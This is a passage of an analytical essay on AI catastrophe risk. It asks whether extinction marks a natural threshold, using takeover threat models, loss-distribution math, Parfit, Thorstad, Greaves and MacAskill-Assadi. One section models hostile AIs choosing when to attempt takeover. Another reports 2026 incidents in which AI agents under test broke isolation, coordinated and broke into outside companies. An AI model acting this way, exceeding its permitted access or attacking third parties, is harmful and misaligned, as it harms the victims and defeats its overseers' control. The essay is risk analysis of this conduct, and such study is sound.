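C is a constant. If m is 1/2 and p is 2, the loss is proportional to how far c exceeds the critical value, so the tail of the losses has the same shape as the tail of c. If c follows a bell curve, enormous losses are practically impossible. Perrier gets heavy-tailed losses by assuming that c can grow without limit and has a heavy tail.

Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of crossing the critical point c* is practically the same as limiting the chance of an enormous loss. That would follow if larger losses needed smaller overshoots, but in the formula they need larger ones. He also mentions a version in which the state approaches infinity just past c*. Larger losses would then need smaller overshoots, and the losses would follow a power law even if c followed a bell curve. But in that version the damage shrinks as c rises further, so a system well past c* would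 be safer than one just past it. That would be strange if c stood for computing power or independence.

Neither version produces a gap between small and total losses. In the main example, the loss is close to zero just past c* and rises from there, so a loss can be any size, including zero. A gap appears only if the new state is always far from the old one, which Perrier assumes in his general description but doesn't derive. The model is more useful as a warning about past records, because every observed loss is zero as long as c stays below c*, whatever would happen above it.

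### Attempts that come too early

The argument for waiting assumes that a system can judge when it is ready. The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that some systems will misjudge this badly, and that the most overconfident one will act first. In a simple simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. Their estimates average the correct answer, 10, with a standard deviation of 2, but the first attack usually comes after about four years.

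With ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, while with three it has a reasonable chance of coming on time. If the AIs' errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of 10 years, the chance that none attacks early is 1 in 8 for three AIs and about 1 in 1,000 for ten.

In a second simulation, developers release increasingly capable AIs over five years. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that attacks 7.6 years too early, because the weaker systems are released first. Waiting is also risky for an AI, since a stronger rival might appear or people might shut it down, so an AI that expects to be replaced has less reason to wait.

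The weak point of these simulations is their assumption that the AIs make independent errors. Many hostile AIs would probably be copies of a few models and misjudge their chances in the same way, so a thousand of them might behave like only a few independent ones. Titotal also concedes that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, though he thinks that very unlikely. The simulations give a good reason to expect failed attacks before a takeover, but they don't estimate how many people those attacks would kill, and all of the attacks might be small.

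### Misuse, accidents and slow collapse

Harm from misuse and accidents doesn't depend on an AI system choosing when to act. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, lists cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, infrastructure failures and job losses, and argues that they could make each other worse and together cause an existential catastrophe. These harms can be any size, from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to an engineered pandemic. But Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI pursues unlimited goals. These assumptions rule out the kind of takeover that would produce a separate cluster, so his account isn't evidence against such a cluster.

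Making systems safer could also leave fewer disasters in the middle of the range. Bales notes that AI might make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents when it does fail. Something like this may have happened with nuclear power. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by more than two-thirds, but the tail became much heavier, with an α of about 0.55. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 accidents in their data. They suggest that better safety measures may have prevented small accidents but led to occasional huge ones, although better reporting of small accidents could explain part of the change.

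Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, an advanced AI causes one sudden and overwhelming event. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust over many years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI has polluted public debate with fabricated evidence, hackers break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

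The accumulative route necessarily produces many small and medium-sized harms, but it still ends abruptly. Kasirzadeh compares the last stage to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The distribution of recorded harms by size then depends on what researchers count as one event, as it does with wars and the clashes within them. In Sornette's example from stock markets, a one-day fall of 10 percent happens about once in four years, so if days were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. Yet crashes of that size have happened repeatedly within a few decades. Someone who studied only single days would miss these crashes, just as someone who recorded each AI harm separately could miss the collapse those harms caused together.

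### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

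These cases count against the simplest form of the all-or-nothing argument. The agents were capable enough to break into real companies and to coordinate in the hundreds, but not to avoid discovery. The range between harmless and unstoppable is therefore at least wide enough to include today's systems.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about systems that plan a takeover. According to METR, the agents weren't trying to take over anything, so their failure to wait doesn't show that a system with larger aims wouldn't wait. We also know only about the break-ins that someone discovered. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A far more capable system might hide for much longer. The reported harm was to computer systems, so all of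 these incidents belong at the bottom of a scale of deaths, which is where the all-or-nothing argument puts every failure before the last one.

### A continuous body and a possible cluster

The most plausible picture combines both views. Misuse, accidents and clumsy attempts at takeover would form a continuous body of disasters, and successful takeovers might form a separate cluster. If q is the share of disasters that are successful takeovers, the exceedance probability is:

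P(N ≥ n) = (1 − q) × B(n) + q × T(n)

B(n) is the chance that a disaster in the body kills at least n people, and T(n) is the chance that a takeover does. T(n) depends on what happens after a takeover, because an AI that takes over doesn't have to kill everyone. Bales describes power-seeking AI as leading either to extinction or to humanity losing control of its future.

The table shows the effect of a small cluster. It covers disasters that kill at least 1,000 people and assumes that the body of the distribution follows a power law with α = 0.67, as wars do. In the last two columns, 1 in 1,000 disasters is a takeover. One of these columns assumes that a takeover kills everyone, and the other that it is equally likely to kill any share of humanity. All of these values are illustrations, not estimates.

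| Deaths, at least | No takeovers | Takeover kills everyone | Takeover kills any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 102 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 93 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 700 |
| 800 million (10%) | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 990 |
| 7.9 billion (99%) | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 30,000 |

At a million deaths, the columns are so close that telling them apart would take a record of many thousands of disasters. At 800 million, they differ by a factor of about ten. Although takeovers are only 1 in 1,000 disasters, they account for about 93 percent of expected deaths if they kill everyone, and about 88 percent if they can kill any share of humanity.

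If takeovers kill everyone, there is a gap in death tolls below extinction. More than nine in ten of the disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill practically all of it. An extinction line would then separate few disasters of similar size, which answers part of the complaint that such lines are arbitrary. But a line at 20 percent or 90 percent of humanity would classify almost every disaster the same way as an extinction line, so the gap gives no reason to put the line exactly at extinction. If takeovers can kill any share of humanity, there is no gap, and the probabilities do nothing to weaken the complaint. The tournament forecasts for AI look closer to having no separate cluster of near-extinction disasters, though medians from two questions can't settle that.

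A death toll is an indirect way to separate AI takeovers from other AI catastrophes. If takeovers are different in kind, the change comes when people can no longer stop the system. A takeover that killed nobody would cross that line, even though a failed attempt that killed ten million people would not. A casualty threshold would miss such a takeover, and how bad it was would depend on the value of the future that followed.

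## Is killing everyone worse in kind than killing almost everyone?

The easiest way to defend an extinction line is to point to the future that a catastrophe destroys. Parfit did this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference in badness between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he expected most people to disagree.

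Parfit's view depends on how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. He thought two groups with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The other group cares less about total happiness than about science, art and moral progress, whose highest achievements would probably come in later centuries.

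### The arithmetic

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so a future life counts as much as a present one. The implications depend on how many future lives there could be. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a figure from Bostrom, who imagines Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion.

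With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them causes 7.92 billion deaths. If the survivors recover fully, the loss is more or less limited to those deaths. A war that kills everyone causes another 80 million deaths and also prevents 10¹⁶ future lives, so the additional loss is about 1.3 million times as large as the loss from the first war.

Parfit's ranking doesn't require so many future lives. The two gaps are equal at 7.84 billion future lives, fewer than the number of people alive now. Anyone who accepts the total view and expects future lives to be good and the survivors to recover should therefore agree with him, even if humanity would otherwise last only another century or so.

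Some people doubt that future lives would be good. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog cites an estimate of a quadrillion future people and argues that, because their suffering would also be vast, it isn't obvious that we should deflect an asteroid. If the suffering outweighed the good, the gap in badness between killing everyone and killing almost everyone would shrink, or killing everyone could even be the less bad outcome.

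One might also doubt that extra happy lives keep adding value. Parfit considers a view on which they add value only up to a limit within any period. This hardly affects the gap between killing everyone and killing almost everyone, because each period has its own limit and extinction prevents happy lives in all later periods. Parfit rejected the view because he thought the badness of miserable lives has no limit. The view would then count a large enough population living in one period as worse than no population at all, even if only one life in ten billion were miserable. The same people spread over many centuries would count as very good, and he couldn't believe that timing alone made that difference.

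### Views that don't add up future lives

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for particular people, and someone who never exists isn't one of them. Extinction is then worse than the 99 percent war only because it kills 80 million more people, and the extinction gap is one ninety-ninth of the survivable gap. On this view, badness rises smoothly with deaths, up to and including extinction.

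A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why it is wrong to leave future people a damaged climate, an example discussed in the New Statesman (2020). Our choices affect which people come into existence, so the people who live with that climate would not have been better off if we had acted differently. They would never have lived. Parfit accepted that such people aren't harmed, but he looked for a theory that would still count the damaged outcome as worse.

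Other views explain the gap between extinction and near-extinction without adding up lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them. Coghlan, in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*, thinks Parfit's emphasis on progress in ethics is too narrow and appeals to the whole range of human achievement, from architecture to medicine. He thinks extinction would be uniquely terrible even if no further progress were possible, partly because of the great variety among people and cultures.

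If variety is what matters, though, much of the loss comes before extinction. A war that killed 99 percent of people would probably end many languages and traditions. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that European colonization drove about 75 percent of Brazil's known indigenous societies to extinction. Each of those losses was permanent, but a line drawn at human extinction leaves them all out. Someone who values cultures has reason to draw a line at the end of each one.

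On *deontological* views, whether an act is right depends on duties and rights as well as its results. If war is wrong because it violates people's right not to be killed, killing everyone violates the rights of 80 million more people than killing 99 percent does, and people who never exist have no right to be born. But someone can also believe in a duty to future generations, which extinction would make impossible to fulfill. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that failing in this duty was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad.

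Deontologists can also accept Parfit's ranking but deny that it tells us what to do. Thorstad mentions views on which people may give priority to their own projects, or must repair past injustices before they promote the welfare of the far future. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, reports a related worry that governments could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. These objections concern what we may do to avoid extinction, so they are compatible with an extinction gap of any size.

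### How people judge the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced his war that kills 99 percent of people with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80 percent catastrophe and the death of everyone from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows how many chose the last two.

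| Participants | Basic version | Zebras | Sterilization | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| U.S. public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the sterilization version, it left people unable to have children. The reminder was a request to consider long-term consequences, with a note that humanity could recover unless everyone died. In the utopia version, survivors had a very long future without war, crime or depression.

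Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The British results support this, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share who chose the extinction gap. The sterilization result is weaker evidence, because the American share wasn't significantly higher than in the basic version.

The utopia version is harder to interpret because it described a good future, stated that humanity would recover from the 80 percent catastrophe, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these changes could have led a participant to switch.

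Neglect of the future may not be the whole explanation either. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Many people may be unsure that adding happy people makes the world better, as the total view assumes, and a reminder about the long term wouldn't change that.

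When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most people evidently don't treat extinction as a danger that outranks everything else, so common intuition can't justify drawing a line at extinction.

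### A state with no way out

Extinction is an *absorbing state*, which in probability theory means a state that a process can enter but never leave. An extinct species can't recover, just as a gambler who has lost everything can't place another bet. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is terrible, but the population can grow back, and a similar catastrophe can happen again.

This matters most for risks that recur. If each century has a 1 percent chance of extinction, the chance of extinction is 63 percent over 100 centuries and more than 99 percent over 500. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance each century of doubling the value of civilization and a 10 percent chance of ending it. The average outcome grows by 80 percent a century, so someone who chooses by the average outcome would take the gamble every time. But after 50 centuries, the chance that anyone is left is about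 half a percent.

The example is a good reason not to judge repeated gambles one at a time. It doesn't show that irreversibility makes extinction infinitely bad, or bad in a special way, since every individual death is irreversible too. Extinction differs because nothing can later make up for the loss, and how much that matters depends on how much good the future would have held.

A population also loses its future before its last member dies. When Hamilton and colleagues compiled their records, one indigenous group in Brazil consisted of a single man, known as Tanaru, and already had no future as a separate population. Likewise, if only one person survived a global catastrophe, humanity would already have lost its future, and that person's death would only add one to the toll.

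### How many survivors are enough?

Let R(s) be the chance that s survivors eventually restore a future as good as the one the catastrophe interrupted. If F is the value of that future, the expected long-run loss is:

expected long-run loss = (1 − R(s)) × F

On the total view, with a very large F, Parfit is right that the extinction gap is greater than the survivable gap only if R, the chance of recovery after the 99 percent war, is above one half. If R is below one half, most of the expected loss comes with the deaths of the first 99 percent.

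The Brazilian records give some idea of how small a population can get and still survive. Among 128 groups that survived contact with outsiders, the median size at the lowest point was 108 people, and three groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations of the century after contact, the chance of extinction was 98 percent for a group of two and about zero for groups larger than 500.

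These figures are probably too optimistic for a global catastrophe. The records cover only groups that survived, and the simulation leaves out inbreeding. Some of the growth came from immigration and mergers with other groups, which a lone remnant of humanity couldn't count on.

Conservation biologists usually give higher numbers. A common rule calls for an effective population of 50 for short-term survival and 500 for the long term. The effective population is roughly the number of individuals that contribute genes to the next generation, and the actual population has to be several times larger. *Nowhere to Go but Up*, a study of a rare rattlesnake, describes the rule as inadequate and cites newer values above 100 and above 1,000. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a median estimate of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. The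 forecasting tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which is close to that median.

A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. If their numbers grew by 2.8 percent a year, the rate at which growth levels off in the Brazilian model, there would be eight billion people again after about 330 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined, because a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth.

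But a population can regrow without rebuilding the society it lost. Colonization caused the complex urban farming societies along Brazil's coasts and major rivers to collapse completely, and population growth doesn't measure that loss. Restoring a technological civilization might take millions of survivors with the right skills. We can't estimate the number from the Brazilian censuses, because the groups they counted lived alongside an outside world.

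A simple formula shows how much depends on this number:

R(s) = s / (s + h)

Here h is the number of survivors at which the chance of recovery is one half. The table uses two illustrative values. The first, 5,000, assumes that biological survival is enough for recovery. This is fairly pessimistic about biology, since conservationists choose minimum populations that give a species much better than even odds of surviving. The second, 50 million, assumes that recovery requires a large part of modern society to survive. Both columns treat a failed recovery as a total loss, which overstates the harm if small communities live on.

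| Share killed | Survivors | Expected share of the future lost, h = 5,000 | Expected share of the future lost, h = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 0.0006% | 6% |
| 99% | 80 million | 0.006% | 38% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If h, the number of survivors at which humanity has a 50 percent chance of recovering, is 5,000, more than 99 percent of the loss comes with the last 0.01 percent of deaths. The loss seems to jump at extinction when plotted against deaths, but plotting it against survivors shows a gradual change, with the chance of recovery falling from 91 percent with 50,000 survivors to 9 percent with 500. A line drawn at extinction would then be misplaced, but only by a few tens of thousands of people out of eight billion.

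If h is 50 million, the loss builds up gradually as the death toll rises from 90 to 99.99 percent, and killing the last 800,000 people adds only about 2 percentage points. Parfit's ranking still holds, but narrowly, since 62 percent of the loss falls between the war that kills 99 percent of people and the war that kills everyone, and 38 percent falls between peace and the first war. If h were above 80 million, the ranking would reverse.

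Even tiny chances of failure matter on the total view. If h is 5,000 and F is 10¹⁶ lives, the 99 percent war has an expected long-run loss of about 600 billion lives, nearly 80 times the number it kills directly. The total view therefore gives no reason to ignore catastrophes that leave survivors, because each one carries some chance of extinction.

Humanity's chance of surviving a catastrophe depends on whether the remaining groups face the same threats, as well as on how many people are left. If 20 isolated groups each had an even chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be about one in a million. But groups that share a ruined climate would probably die out together.

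Whether survivors can recover also depends on the cause. After a nuclear war ends, they can start to rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario in which a powerful AI system, indifferent to human survival, causes extinction by modifying the Earth's environment on a large scale. People still alive partway through would have little chance of recovery, however many there were.

### What if humanity won't last long anyway?

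All these calculations take the size of the future as given. Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely can't assume a vast future. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting another 100 centuries is about 1 in 5 billion. Bostrom's scenario requires humanity to last ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to face a risk below about two in a million per century.

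Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the centuries to come is:

V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent per century, the expected future is worth 999 centuries, but at 20 percent it is worth only four. At eight billion lives per century, four centuries hold 32 billion lives. Assuming that the survivors of the 99 percent war recover, the difference between that war and extinction is then about four times as large as the difference between peace and that war, compared with 1.3 million times in the earlier calculation. Parfit's ranking still holds, but extinction is no longer vastly worse than every other catastrophe.

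In this model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, however high the risk is. If the risk is 20 percent, the reduction raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and surviving the century is worth v/r, or five centuries. If the risk is 2 percent, the reduction raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about extinction doesn't make preventing it more valuable, and that in models where each century is better than the last, pessimism makes it less valuable.

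Thorstad applies the point to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity program. In one of their models, the program costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. If Thorstad assumes a 20 percent risk per century of extinction from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, but if he assumes a total risk of 1 percent, it hardly changes.

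The main reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later, which is known as the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. If the risk eventually drops to 0.01 percent, the reduction is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the period. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It is worth giving up a great deal to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

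So the reply needs a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wise enough to manage its own power, but Thorstad objects that they give few details of how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument. In his model, as a society grows richer, it has more to lose and less to gain from further consumption. Under certain conditions, its best policy is to spend so much on safety that the risk falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists worry mainly about new technology. The model also assumes that societies choose the best policy, although safety benefits everyone and each country would prefer others to pay for it.

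Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. If this argument is right, the decades when people build such systems could determine how safe all later centuries are, and the extinction gap might be nearly as large as Parfit thought. Permanent control by a single entity could itself be a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

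## Is existential catastrophe itself a matter of degree?

A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it never killed anyone, because Bostrom defines the term to include the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. Extinction is fairly clear-cut, but a regime might prevent 10, 40 or 95 percent of what humanity could have achieved, and the definition doesn't specify how large a loss counts as drastic.

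Bostrom gives only a rough answer. His 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, lists equivalents of existential catastrophe for a single person: death, permanent severe brain injury, or a lifetime in prison. Imprisonment is a matter of degree, since sentences vary in length. In 2013 he describes a *flawed realization*, in which humanity develops the most advanced technology possible but achieves "but a small part of the value" that was achievable. He also counts a civilization that dies out with the universe as a success if it first realized "a reasonably large part" of its potential. He doesn't classify the outcomes between a small part and a reasonably large part.

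Bostrom himself gives a reason why those outcomes are hard to ignore. The future may be so long that even a slight permanent inefficiency adds up to an enormous loss. On his conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, wasting 1 percent of the future loses the equivalent of 100 trillion lives. That is more than 12,000 times the death toll of a war that kills 99 percent of people, yet hardly anyone would call a 1 percent loss drastic.

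### Where Greaves's definitions put the boundary

Greaves compares several ways to make the definition precise. One is to judge events after the fact, so that an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure that a dictatorship was an existential catastrophe until it had lasted for the rest of history. Helping a stranger across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if a long chain of accidents led from it to a totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not necessarily wrong.

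She prefers to judge events by how much they reduce the expected value of the future. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if:

E[V] − E[V given C] > θ × (E[V] − E[V given X])

V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and θ is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 percent for θ but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

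The choice of θ can determine whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. Suppose an overthrow would restore everything humanity had hoped for, and the regime is otherwise as bad as extinction. The takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe whether θ is 50 or 90 percent. If the chance of overthrow were 30 percent, the takeover would count at 50 percent but not at 90.

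The choice of θ also affects which wars count as existential catastrophes. On the more pessimistic recovery curve above, humanity has an even chance of recovering from 50 million survivors, so a war would count at θ = 50 percent if it left fewer than 50 million people alive. At θ = 90 percent, it would have to leave fewer than about 5.6 million.

Many writers define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but "potential" can be read in several ways. Greaves considers whether it could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, so on this reading no event would destroy any potential. "Potential" could also mean the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. That leaves out locked-in dictatorships,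 which are catastrophic because the people in charge won't follow the best course. Greaves concludes that the most sensible reading of potential is simply expected value.

Expected value depends on whose probabilities we use. They can't simply be a person's actual beliefs, since someone who became gloomy about humanity's prospects after a bad day would then have to count that day as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, but people have different evidence. In one of her examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If the public's evidence supports a 60 percent chance of overthrow, the takeover reduces the future's expected value by 40 percent on the public's evidence and by nearly 100 percent on the inner circle's. At θ = 50 percent, the takeover is an existential catastrophe relative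 to the inner circle's evidence but not the public's. Greaves accepts that the label is relative to the person who applies it.

If the public later discovers that the regime is permanent, the expected value of the future collapses on that day, so the discovery seems to be the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this conclusion by asking what the discovery would cause. It wouldn't make the regime more permanent, so the takeover was the catastrophe. She could also have used objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows, but she thinks it is unclear which science or level of description should supply them.

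Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose that settling space would make the future far better, and that humanity has a middling chance of doing it. An event that rules out settlement is then an existential catastrophe. If humanity was almost certain never to settle space, the same event reduces expected value only slightly and doesn't count.

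### Do futures come in two kinds?

A vague boundary does little harm if few outcomes fall near it. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that many actions besides reducing existential risk might affect humanity's long-term potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't favor one kind of action over the others. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and is "a less useful tool" if they vary continuously in how good they are.

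MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that this condition, which they call *Dichotomy*, probably fails. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all likely futures are either near-worthless or near-best, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. This differs from a gap in death tolls, because a bloodless but permanent tyranny would count as near-worthless. If Dichotomy is true, the only way to improve the long-run future is to shift probability from near-worthless futures to near-best ones, which is roughly the aim of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

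To show what goes wrong if Dichotomy is false, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action x into two parts:

overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline in which we waste the time or money. The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing the value of the future if we avoid catastrophe.

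In their example, terrorists can make bioweapons capable of killing everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to 0. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization at all future times by 5 percent. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore makes the future worse by 0.04 overall, but anyone who follows maxipok would create it.

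The verdict depends on the numbers. The world government breaks even if the risk without it is 5 percent, and it does better if the danger persists. If it prevented a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century, it would make up for the loss after about five centuries, as long as most of the future's value lay beyond that. Still, a person following maxipok would never weigh the 5 percent loss.

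Changing the meaning of "drastic" doesn't fix this. If a 5 percent loss counted as drastic, the world government would itself be a certain existential catastrophe. Followers of maxipok would then reject it even if the risk of extinction were 50 percent, because they would treat a 5 percent loss as equivalent to everyone's death. Any cutoff produces some mistake of this kind when outcomes lie on both sides of it.

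### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom expected two clusters because many sufficiently good civilizations might eventually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to reach 1 percent of the possible value would end up with, say, 90 percent.

One argument for this is that people benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves as they grow richer, while the satisfaction of doing good may shrink much more slowly. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. With an income of a million, they would spend 1,000 on themselves and the other 99.9 percent on moral causes, even though they care about those causes only slightly. In a future of enormous wealth, most resources might therefore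 go toward the good.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out. A person might want to collect star systems the way others collect stamps, or many people might each want to be the richest. People can also spend resources on mistaken moral goals, such as building endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

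Defenders of convergence can argue that people who sincerely want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share their evidence. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to think such people will be in charge.

### Does value level off?

Futures might also cluster because value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, with no war and little suffering. Intuitively, nobody should give up a guarantee of this society for a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. This suggests the society already has a large share of all possible value.

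The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, or survival would add little value. The value of an action would also depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations. If there is a lot, anything humanity does is a tiny step along the curve, and over such a small step the curve is almost a straight line. Someone who believes in the ceiling might then act much like someone who doesn't.

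Badness is a greater problem, for a reason that resembles Parfit's for rejecting limits on the value of happy lives. A world with ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures would range from mildly to unimaginably bad without clustering. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a good civilization in one of them comes near the ceiling on value, a future that devotes all of them to suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a chance of about 1 in 10²² of such a future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. People who accept the ceiling would then have reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok requires.

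Vast suffering may be unlikely unless someone creates it deliberately, perhaps as a threat, because beings whose lives were worse than death would usually end them. But the problem remains unless such suffering is extraordinarily unlikely.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Even without a ceiling or convergence, outcomes would fall into two clusters if the best use of matter and energy were vastly better than anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. They ask whether the best uses yield, on average, more than a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as the other positive uses people are likely to choose. If so, a civilization that fails to produce valorium is nearly worthless compared with one that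 produces it.

How likely the future is to be worthless depends on what future people are likely to do, so it isn't enough to show that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most arrangements of matter aren't cars either, but General Motors reliably makes cars.

There is little evidence on how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the difference may be large. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure.

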